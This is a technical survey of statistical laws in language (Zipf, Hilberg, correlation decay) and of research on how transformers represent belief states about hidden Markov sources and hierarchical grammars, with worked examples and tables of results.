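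Under Zipf's law, the $r$th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r$. In Shannon's data, "the" made up 7.1% of words and "of" 3.4%, and the formula $0.1/r$ fitted well. The formula cannot hold beyond rank 8,727, where the frequencies would add up to 100%. Dębowski notes that the pattern breaks down somewhere beyond rank 1,000 to 10,000. The law does not depend on word order, so it still holds if we shuffle every word in a book. Even random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces a similar pattern.

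Zipf's law can produce Hilberg's law when texts are also consistent about facts. *Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) makes this precise with a source called the Santa Fe process. The source draws on an infinite list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a coin flip. At each step it picks fact number $k$ with probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha>1$, and states the fact's number and answer. The answer carries one bit of information the first time it appears and is perfectly predictable after that. A text of length $n$ mentions roughly $n^{1/\alpha}$ different facts, so its entropy contains a term that grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$, which is Hilberg's law with $\beta=1/\alpha$.

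The Santa Fe process has a positive entropy rate because the choice of the next fact remains random. Dębowski also constructs a source that obeys both laws but has an entropy rate of zero. So even if English obeys both laws, its entropy rate could be zero or positive.

### Chains, trees and the decay of correlations

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, asked which kinds of source can produce correlations that fade slowly with distance. They started with a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Let $M$ be its table of transition probabilities. For a chain that can reach every state and does not cycle, the probabilities after $n$ steps are

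$$(M^n)_{ba}=\mu_b+\lambda^n A_{ba},$$

where $\mu_b$ is the long-run frequency of symbol $b$, $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $M$ in size, which is below 1, and $A_{ba}$ is nearly constant for large $n$. The starting symbol matters only through the second term, which shrinks exponentially. The mutual information depends on the square of this term, so it falls like $\lambda^{2n}$. The same holds for hidden Markov models, because the visible symbols cannot share more information than the hidden states do.

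For example, a two-state chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 has $\lambda=0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the correlation between symbols $n$ steps apart is $0.8^n$. This is about 0.11 at distance 10 and $2\times10^{-10}$ at distance 100. Under a $1/n$ law, the correlation would be 0.1 at distance 10 and 0.01 at distance 100. The two laws give nearly equal correlations at distance 10 but differ by a factor of about 50 million at distance 100.

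Lin and Tegmark's alternative is a branching grammar. It begins with a single symbol and replaces it with $q$ new ones, each of which depends at random on its parent. It then does the same to each of those, and so on. After $u$ rounds the text has $q^u$ symbols. Two symbols at distance $n$ typically have a common ancestor about $\log_q n$ levels up, so the path between them through the tree has only about $2\log_q n$ links. The correlation still shrinks by a constant factor per link, but the number of links grows so slowly that the result is a power law:

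$$\lambda^{2\log_q n}=n^{-2\log_q(1/\lambda)}.$$

Suppose each symbol has two children, and each child copies its parent with probability 0.9. Every link then multiplies the correlation by 0.8, as each step did in the chain, and the correlation falls with distance $n$ like $n^{-0.64}$.

| Distance | Chain | Branching grammar | $1/n$ law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
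| 1,000 | about $10^{-97}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Giving a Markov chain a longer memory is not a practical solution. With just four symbols and a memory of 1,000, it would need more than $10^{602}$ parameters. A hidden Markov model can imitate a power law over any limited range by mixing fast and slow exponentials. Measurements can therefore exclude small finite-state models of text, but not every finite-state model. *Predictability, complexity and learning* describes an older objection, by Cover and King, that reported power laws must be wrong because no Markov chain can produce them, and replies that language need not be a Markov chain.

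The theorems are sound, but the evidence that they explain English is mixed. Lin and Tegmark found rough power laws in Wikipedia, French texts, magazine articles, the human genome and music by Bach, but warned that much of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and HTML-like markup in Wikipedia. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result, but in two other datasets the mutual information fell exponentially and was almost flat after ten characters. The measurements by Scheibner and colleagues may reconcile these findings, because they show a steep drop followed by a weak tail that estimation error would hide if there were less data.

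*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) tested the key assumption in Lin and Tegmark's explanation, that correlations shrink exponentially with distance through the tree. Using sentences with known grammatical structure, it found that correlations follow a power law over this distance too. The grammar of real sentences therefore does not satisfy the assumption, though some other hierarchy, such as the organisation of a text into topics, still could.

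Correlations between pairs of symbols also say little about how much a long context helps. Chen and colleagues give the example of a source that picks one token at random and repeats it for ever. Any two tokens are perfectly correlated at any distance, yet a predictor needs only the last one. They also constructed two families of sources whose pairwise correlations decay identically, while the information shared between blocks grows as a power law in one and only logarithmically in the other. For prediction, the block measure is the relevant one, since it adds up how much $H_k$ falls when the context grows from $k$ to $k+n$ tokens:

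$$2H(x_{1:n})-H(x_{1:2n})=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(H_k-H_{k+n}\big).$$

### Repeated sequences in human and model text

If models have learned these long-range patterns, the text they generate should contain them. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) tests this by counting repeated strings of characters. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter strings, but only three are distinct, so it has two repetitions. In a novel of about 590,000 characters, some strings of nearly 60 characters occur more than once.

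Tanaka-Ishii used the repetitions to estimate the Rényi entropy of strings of length $m$. In its simplest version this is $-\log_2\sum_w p_w^2$, where $p_w$ is the frequency of string $w$ and the sum is the chance that two randomly chosen strings match. She then fitted two laws for how the entropy grows with $m$, a power law $m^{\beta}$ like Hilberg's and a slower "log-power" law $(\log m)^{\gamma}$. A larger exponent means that new strings keep appearing faster and old ones recur less. She asked four OpenAI models for long stories in 20 parts, collected 100 stories from each, and compared them with human-written books of similar length.

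| Model | Average length (characters) | $\beta$, model | $\beta$, human | $\gamma$, model | $\gamma$, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

The human averages vary little with length, while the newer models have clearly higher exponents than the older ones. GPT-5 is therefore further from the human average than GPT-4o mini, even though it is the stronger model. Tanaka-Ishii interprets this to mean that people return more often to what they have already established, while models generate more of their text locally. Human books also differ much more from one another than stories by the same model do.

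She suggests that next-token training and limited use of context may be responsible, but the experiment cannot show this, because the models were also trained further as assistants and the instruction to write in 20 parts may also have shaped the stories. On another measure, the growth of the longest repeated string, GPT-5's average was close to that of human text.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that the power law is the right form. The log-power law fitted better for 66 of the 100 longest human texts, but for only 33 of the 100 shortest. These results favor the log-power law for the longest texts but don't refute Hilberg, particularly since the fits omit the linear term $H_\infty n$ and use Rényi rather than Shannon entropy.

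### Why the exponents are uncertain

Estimates of Hilberg's exponent $\beta$ range from 0.5, from Shannon's data on 100 characters, to 0.95, from compression programs run on millions of tokens. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in method. The exponent matters beyond linguistics because Cagnetta and colleagues used the decay of $H_n$ to predict learning curves.

Counting how often strings occur quickly becomes unreliable as the strings get longer. With an alphabet of 45 characters, there are about 4 million possible strings of length four and 8 billion of length six. Most never appear in a sample, so a simple count makes text look more predictable than it is. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, used contexts of up to six symbols and extrapolated to infinity with an exponential curve. The resulting estimates were 0.716 bits per word for human writing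 and about 0.6 for model text. Both are well below Shannon's lower bound of about 3 bits per word, and the extrapolated entropy for some of the model text was negative, which is impossible.

Undersampling has the opposite effect on mutual information, making unrelated symbols look related. This error matters most at large distances, where the true mutual information is close to zero. Scheibner and colleagues could keep the error small because they used only 93 different characters. Tokens would have been far harder, since a vocabulary of 100,000 has ten billion possible pairs. The problem is even worse for whole blocks. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier estimate of $\beta\approx0.82$ whose underlying numbers were inconsistent, because a block of 50 tokens appeared to share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which include the first 50.

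Compression programs and language models avoid counting, but they introduce other errors. A compressor's inefficiency tends to grow with the length of the text, which inflates the exponent. With a language model, researchers estimate shared information by subtracting one loss from another. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference can be higher or lower than the true shared information. Chen and colleagues think their estimates of $\beta$ are probably too low.

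Even perfect measurements over a limited range would not determine the entropy rate. For example, two made-up curves for bits per character, $2n^{-0.12}$ and $0.34+2.04\,n^{-0.2}$, never differ by more than about 0.02 bits between 100 and 10,000 characters, yet as $n$ grows the first falls to zero and the second levels off at 0.34. Dębowski warns that the fits that have led researchers to suggest an entropy rate of zero for language are unstable in this way.

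Earlier work, based partly on Shakespeare's complete works, estimated the exponent for the growth of the longest repeated string at about 3. Tanaka-Ishii found typical values only slightly above 2 for individual books, and suspects that combining many works by one author inflated the earlier estimate.

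## Hidden-state models and the beliefs transformers keep about them

The decay of $H_n$ measures how much a longer context improves prediction, but it doesn't show which facts about the context a predictor has to keep. To study this, researchers train transformers on artificial sources with a hidden state. They can calculate exactly what probability an ideal predictor would assign to each hidden state after each token, and then look for those probabilities in the network.

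### From Markov chains to hidden states

The simplest statistical language model is the n-gram model, which predicts the next token from the previous $n-1$ by counting what followed them in a corpus. It is a Markov chain with a memory of $n-1$ tokens, and its table of counts becomes unmanageably large unless $n$ is small.

A hidden Markov model gets a long memory more cheaply. The source has $d$ hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities

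$$T^{(x)}_{ij}=\Pr(\text{emit }x\text{ and move to state }j\mid\text{state }i).$$

If the row vector $\eta$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the probability of a sequence is a product of matrices:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\eta\,T^{(x_1)}T^{(x_2)}\cdots T^{(x_L)}\,\mathbf 1.$$

The multiplication adds up the probabilities of every path through the hidden states that could have produced the sequence.

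For example, suppose a source has states A and B and keeps its state with probability 0.9. It emits 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits 1. Then

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.03&0.27\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.02\\0.07&0.63\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry, $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, is the probability of emitting 0 in state A and staying there. If the two states are equally likely at the start, $\eta=(0.5,0.5)$, the formula gives the string 00 a probability of 0.3525.

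A generalised hidden Markov model uses the same formula, but its vectors and matrices may contain negative numbers, as long as the probabilities of sequences are still valid. Some sources need fewer dimensions in this form than hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model.

### Updating a belief

Someone who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can still work out how likely each hidden state is. This probability distribution is the belief state. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind.) By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state $j$ is the joint probability of token $x$ and state $j$, divided by the total probability of $x$:

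$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Suppose the first token in the example is 0. The probability that the source was in state A when it emitted the token is $0.4/(0.4+0.15)=0.727$. The source may then have switched states, so the probability that it is in A now is $0.727\times0.9+0.273\times0.1=0.682$. The probability that the next token is 0 is therefore $0.682\times0.8+0.318\times0.3=0.641$, up from 0.55 before the first token. The matrix formula combines the first two steps.

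| Context | Belief that the source is in A | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 00 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| 001 | 0.504 | 0.552 |

The contexts 00 and 10 end in the same token but lead to different predictions. Every older token shifts the belief a little, so no Markov chain with a fixed-length memory reproduces this source exactly. Still, the belief in A is a single number that contains all the information in the context relevant to prediction.

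### Causal states

The contexts 10 and 001 look different but lead to almost the same belief, so a predictor loses very little by treating them alike. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on prediction in chaotic systems, turns this observation into a definition. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future:

$$x\sim x'\quad\text{if}\quad p(\text{future}\mid x)=p(\text{future}\mid x')\ \text{ for every future}.$$

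The groups of equivalent pasts are called causal states, and they can be defined without knowing the mechanism behind the sequence. The earlier two-symbol source that never repeats a 1 has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. The source with states A and B has infinitely many, because even a run of 0s produces a new belief at each step. Predicting a sequence can therefore require far more states than generating it.

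Two pasts are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for the whole future, which is a stricter condition than giving the same probabilities for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next token is the random bit. If the reader sees 10 instead, either the 1 or the 0 could have been the random bit. The next token is 0 with probability one half in both cases, but the next two tokens are 00 half the time after 01 and never after 10. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these contexts and would make a worse prediction one token later.

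### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers represent such beliefs even though they are trained only to predict the next token. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state has a different most likely token, which the source emits 85% of the time when in that state.

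A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each of the three tokens moves the point by its own fixed rule, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller region. The points reachable by applying these rules repeatedly, in every possible order, form a fractal, a shape made of smaller copies of itself.

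Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences. They fitted a linear probe, $b\approx Wa+c$, from the residual-stream vector $a$ to the correct belief $b$, using the same $W$ and $c$ for every context. The probe recovered the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When fitted on only 20% of the contexts, it worked nearly as well on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the probe mapped every context to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

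On its own, this result is weaker than it looks, because only the linear arrangement of the beliefs is new. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so any network that predicts well must encode the belief in its last layer.

A second source tests whether the network represents more than next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between beliefs closely matched distances between the corresponding vectors in the network ($R^2=0.95$). Distances between next-token probabilities explained much less ($R^2=0.31$). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. No single layer contained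 all of these distinctions, so the probe worked only on the vectors from every layer joined together.

The paper cites a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing these beliefs linearly, so the linear representation comes from training.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps. The excess loss and the error of the belief probe both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. In one run ten times longer still, the probe error fell, then rose, then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the exact belief, so it may settle on a close approximation. The excess loss and probe error are correlated, but the experiment doesn't show that better beliefs caused better predictions.

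### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, because each belief depends on the previous one. Attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do instead. It can start from the belief with no context and add a separate correction for each past token:

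$$\Pr(s_t)+\sum_{r\le t}\big[\Pr(s_t\mid x_r)-\Pr(s_t)\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the hidden state after token $t$.

For the source with states A and B, one 0 raises the probability of A by 0.182, and this effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further step. After 00, adding these effects to the initial 0.5 gives $0.5+0.182+0.145=0.827$, while the exact belief is 0.781. After four 0s the sum is 1.04, which is not a valid probability, while the exact belief is 0.841. The sum is too high because each 0 adds as much as it would alone, even though the earlier 0s already made A likely.

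For Mess3, the theory predicts that the attention paid to a token $n$ places back is proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in trained one-layer transformers. Just after attention, the vectors formed a fractal whose shape matched the sum of corrections instead of the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer then stretched and compressed the fractal into nearly the correct shape, but there is no formula yet for this step.

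If $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative, and the source is less likely than usual to be in the same state at the next step. The corrections must then alternate in sign with distance, but softmax weights are never negative. The theory therefore predicted that transformers with one head would do worse on such sources, and they did. Transformers with two heads succeeded by using one head for even distances and the other, with value vectors pointing the opposite way, for odd distances.

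This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, since the theory gives the attention weights and the directions of the value vectors as well as the information they carry. But Mess3 is unusually convenient because the best attention weights depend almost entirely on distance, whereas in "The keys to the cabinet" they depend on the words. Even within Mess3, the match was closest when tokens gave moderate evidence about the state.

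### Several hidden factors at once

Text depends on many hidden factors at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the current sentence. A belief that assigned a probability to every combination of these factors would be enormous. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers instead keep a separate belief about each factor.

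The training data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were generalised hidden Markov models with three dimensions and four symbols each. Each combination of the five outputs became a single token, which gave $3^3\times4^2=432$ tokens, and nothing in the training data indicated that a token had parts.

A vector for one factor has three entries with a fixed sum, so it varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs need $5\times2=10$ dimensions, while a joint belief needs $3^5-1=242$. If the factors are independent given the tokens, each matrix is a tensor product,

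$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_5^{(x)},$$

and the five beliefs update separately without losing any information. The paper compares three regimes:

| How the factors are related | Are separate beliefs exact? | What the transformers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | Yes | Separate beliefs |
| In a chain, where each factor depends on the outputs of those before it | Yes | Separate beliefs |
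| Independent, but a random token sometimes replaces the true one | No | Separate beliefs at first, then more dimensions if the noise was strong |

In the independent regime, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream after training. A joint belief would have needed 135 by the same measure. The subspaces for the five factors were close to orthogonal. A wider network with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the factoring.

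Random replacement links the beliefs because the observer does not know which tokens are noise. If a token looks very unlikely for the first factor, it is probably a replacement, so it is also weaker evidence about the other four. Separate beliefs cannot represent this connection. Even so, every network compressed its representation to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With strong noise, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better.

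Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. The order of learning is clear, but it may have a simpler cause. Softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, so a network that adds one contribution per factor gets independent factors right immediately. It can learn the links between factors later, as a smaller correction. Also, each factor's belief in these sources corresponds exactly to its next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment shows how transformers arrange predictive information but cannot show that they keep beliefs beyond the next token.

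### Searching ordinary language for beliefs

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector in the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. He or she grouped 16,384 features from layer 20 by direction and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Thirteen groups passed this screening. The same method had recovered all five known factors of an artificial source, though imprecisely.

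Three unrelated features that respond to different contexts can also produce a triangle, so a triangle alone does not indicate a belief. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of the five passed in both. None of three groups assembled from random features passed.

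This is weak evidence, because if the real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time. The test is also uneven, since it takes two numbers to give a position in a triangle and a single feature supplies only one. A comparison with the best pair of features would be fairer.

Levinson also pushed the model's vectors towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed as expected. The best group, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, scored 0.419. But the best random group scored 0.358, higher than most of the real groups. In the best real group, the corner for the second person did not reliably match second-person text even without intervention. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says they do not confirm that the model tracks beliefs.

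### Objections to the belief-state account

One objection is that the account cannot be wrong, because any distribution over token sequences comes from some hidden Markov model if we allow infinitely many states. Shai and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024. They would reply that the theory concerns the network, and that once we specify a source, it predicts a particular shape that may or may not be there. This works for Mess3, but nobody can specify the source for English, so the theory does not yet predict any particular shape there. A small hidden Markov model cannot stand in for the source, because it cannot reproduce the long-range dependencies in text. The full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so the network would have to compress it. Factoring is one way to do so, but the theory does not specify what else a network should discard.

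Another objection is that a linear probe may find information that the network never uses. The 2024 study did not test whether the network uses the beliefs that probes find. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) runs that test on the same Mess3 network, where researchers can calculate the correct output for any altered belief. It reports that unregularised probes, which put no penalty on large weights, "favor intervention-unfaithful features". Such a probe can read the belief accurately along a direction in the network's activations, even though changing the activations along that direction gives the wrong output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe on OLMo 2 1B read the belief about a three-state source well, but intervening on that belief had no effect, even when the intervention replaced the entire residual vector. The model's predictions apparently reached the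 output by some other route.

In other experiments, interventions did change the model's output. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match that distribution. As the mean varied, the model's internal vectors traced a curve. Moving a vector along the curve shifted the predicted mean and roughly kept the spread, while moving it in a straight line made the spread too large. This suggests that some interventions fail because they put the network into states it never normally enters. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate them for emotions such as sadness. Probes on the story text predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering changed the ratings. When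 the steering directions came from the probes, the researchers had to steer seven layers together, because later layers undid a change made to only one.

Transformers therefore plausibly use their beliefs in some cases, but not in at least one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a higher standard of proof. The hypothesized states should predict transitions in new data, interventions on them should have the specific effects the theory predicts, and researchers should compare the results with those from an untrained transformer.

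In practice, nobody knows the hidden states of natural text, so there is no correct belief to compare with. In the story experiment, the researchers chose the emotions themselves and compared the probes with the model's own ratings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) supplied a correct answer by having a Gemma model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable slightly steered each token. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. It stayed in a state for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring one. Because Jerpelea controlled the variable and could compute the Gemma model's probabilities, the ideal belief was known at every token.

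A transformer with 110 million weights, trained only on this text, tracked the variable. A linear probe explained about half of the variation in the ideal belief ($R^2=0.49$) and identified the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. But another transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any state at random, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from detecting the current state from its effects on the text, and only a small part from having learned how the states follow one another. The difference disappeared before the first switch in each document, where information about the transitions doesn't help. This is the best evidence so far that belief tracking still occurs in realistic text, though it involves one artificial variable and a small network.

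### Training a model to keep a belief state

Next-token training does not force a transformer to put a complete belief into its final vector, because attention can retrieve earlier tokens at later steps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training objective that forces it to. A small extra network must predict the transformer's next final vector, $h_{t+1}$, from the current vector $h_t$ and the next token.

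They prove that if both the next-token prediction and this vector prediction are perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the context that matters for predicting later tokens. From $h_t$ alone, one can compute the probabilities of the next token, draw a token, compute $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and that token, and repeat to the end of the text. So $h_t$ determines the probability of every possible continuation.

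Teoh and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes through Manhattan, on Countdown (a puzzle where you reach a target number using arithmetic) and on ordinary text. The figures below use the longest prediction horizon they report for each task.

| Measure | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid taxi routes for unfamiliar trips | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid taxi routes despite forced detours | 85.0% | 95.0% |
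| Effective dimensions of the final vector, taxi task | 160 | 53 |
| Countdown puzzles solved | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Average accuracy on language benchmarks, 1.3 billion weights | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.52 | 10.88 |

The gains on the structured tasks are large, but they may not all come from belief states. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead, with no requirement on its vectors, did equally well on detours and solved 57.3% of the Countdown puzzles. On ordinary text the benefit was small, and next-token prediction became slightly worse, with a loss about 0.034 nats per token higher, calculated from perplexity.

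## Grammar models with nested structure

A hidden Markov model with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, because every open bracket is one more thing to remember. Phrases also nest, as when a noun phrase contains another noun phrase, which contains a third. Linguists describe this structure with grammars. A grammar with probabilities attached can generate text, and we can work out what an ideal predictor of that text would do.

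### A small grammar

A context-free grammar consists of terminal symbols (the tokens), nonterminal symbols (types of phrase), a start symbol, and rules $A\to\alpha$ that replace a nonterminal $A$ with a string $\alpha$. "Context-free" means that a rule for $A$ applies regardless of the symbols around $A$. A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of each nonterminal's rules add up to one. In this made-up example, the start symbol is NP (noun phrase), PP is a prepositional phrase and P is a preposition.

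| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| NP → NP PP | 0.4 |
| NP → keys, NP → cabinets, NP → offices | 0.2 each |
| PP → P NP | 1 |
| P → to, P → in | 0.5 each |

The grammar generates "keys to cabinets" by first replacing NP with NP PP (probability 0.4). The new NP becomes "keys" (0.2) and PP becomes P NP (1). Then P becomes "to" (0.5) and the last NP becomes "cabinets" (0.2). The probability of the phrase is the product of these probabilities, $0.4\times0.2\times1\times0.5\times0.2=0.008$.

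The string "keys to cabinets in offices" has two derivations, or parse trees, one in which the cabinets are in the offices and one in which the keys are. Both trees use the same rules and each has probability 0.00032, so the string has probability 0.00064. The number of trees grows quickly with the number of prepositional phrases, and a noun followed by ten of these phrases has 16,796 trees.

### Summing over all parse trees

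The inside algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the trees without listing them. For each stretch of text from token $i$ to token $j$ and each nonterminal $A$, it computes the probability $\beta_{ij}(A)$ that $A$ generates exactly that stretch. Single tokens come straight from the rules. For longer stretches,

$$\beta_{ij}(A)=\sum_{A\to BC}\Pr(A\to BC)\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}\beta_{ik}(B)\,\beta_{k+1,j}(C),$$

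where $k$ is the place at which the stretch splits in two. In the example, "to cabinets" and "in offices" each get 0.1 as a PP. "Keys to cabinets" gets 0.008 as an NP, and "to cabinets in offices" gets 0.004 as a PP. The whole string can split after "keys" or after "cabinets", so its probability is $0.4\times(0.2\times0.004+0.008\times0.1)=0.00064$. The work grows with the cube of the length, while the number of trees grows exponentially.

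To predict the next token, an ideal predictor also has to sum over every way the text could continue, which an extension of the algorithm does. In the small grammar, the probability that the phrase ends is 0.6 after one noun, 0.36 after two and 0.27 after three, because a longer phrase has more places to attach another prepositional phrase. After "keys to cabinets", which has two nouns, the ideal predictor gives 0.36 to the end token and 0.32 each to "to" and "in".

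Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, provided early evidence that transformers learn something like this computation. They trained GPT-style models on artificial grammars whose sentences ran to hundreds of tokens and were too ambiguous to parse piece by piece. The models learned to generate correct sentences, and their hidden vectors captured the parse structure. Attention moved information in a pattern that resembled the algorithm's table of stretches. The models handled corrupted openings well only if the training data also contained errors, which fits the fact that next-token training hardly constrains a model in contexts missing from its data.

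### The random hierarchy model

Learning a grammar from examples alone is a hard problem in general, and the experiment did not explain how much data it takes. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, simplified the grammar until they could calculate an answer. Their random hierarchy model has these parameters:

- $L$, the number of levels in the tree
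- $s$, the number of children of each symbol, so every string has $d=s^L$ tokens
- $v$, the number of symbols available at each level
- $m$, the number of equally likely rules for each symbol
- $n_c$, the number of class labels that can stand at the top

The task is to name a sequence's class from its tokens. The rules are drawn at random, except that no two symbols can produce the same group of children. If a symbol can become ab, cb or ca, these three pairs are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the class.

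Each tree involves $(d-1)/(s-1)$ choices of rule, so there are $n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ different strings. Networks with two layers learned the task only after seeing a substantial fraction of them. Networks deeper than the tree needed about

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L=n_c\,d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$$

examples, which is a fixed power of the input length. For $s=2$ and $m=v=n_c=8$, the numbers are:

| Levels | Input length | Examples a deep network needs | All possible strings |
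|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | $1.7\times10^{7}$ |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | $7.9\times10^{28}$ |

The measurements for two-layer networks used inputs of only four tokens, so their exponential growth with length is an extrapolation.

Deep networks can learn from so little data because they can identify synonyms, which are token pairs produced by the same symbol, from class frequencies. These frequencies are found by counting how often each class occurs among the strings that contain a given pair of neighbouring tokens at a fixed place. Synonyms have the same class frequencies because they affect the class only through the symbol they share. Pairs from different symbols have slightly different frequencies because the random rules favour some symbols under some classes. Once a network has grouped the synonyms, it can treat each group as one symbol and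 repeat the process on the resulting shorter string, which has one level fewer.

Comparing these differences with the error in the counts gives the amount of data needed. A class reaches a given place through $m^L$ equally likely sequences of rules, spread over $mv$ possible groups of children. Each group therefore gets $m^L/(mv)$ sequences on average, and its frequency varies by a relative amount of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$. Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)$ have a given class and a given group, so the relative counting error is about $(P/n_cmv)^{-1/2}$. This error equals the variation in frequency when $P=n_cm^L$.

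Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing rules that removed the correlations between groups of tokens and classes. The tree was as regular as before, but deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all strings. A hierarchy therefore isn't enough to make a language learnable. The symbols at its lower levels must also produce measurable correlations.

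### Synonyms and later tokens

Language models get no class labels, but Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed that a later token can play the same role. Two synonymous pairs have the same correlations with the last token of the string. These correlations weaken with distance through the tree, so a learner needs more data to detect them for distant pairs. To reconstruct $\ell$ levels of hidden symbols, it needs about

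$$P_\ell\simeq\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f},\qquad f=\frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of possible groups of children that the grammar uses.

With $L=4$, $s=2$, $v=16$ and $m=4$, this comes to about 350,000 strings for all three intermediate levels. An n-gram model that counted whole contexts would have to cover $1.7\times10^{10}$ strings. The hierarchical strategy needs fewer because the 15 tokens of context affect the prediction of the last token only through five symbols: the last token's immediate neighbour, one hidden symbol at each of three levels, and the symbol at the top.

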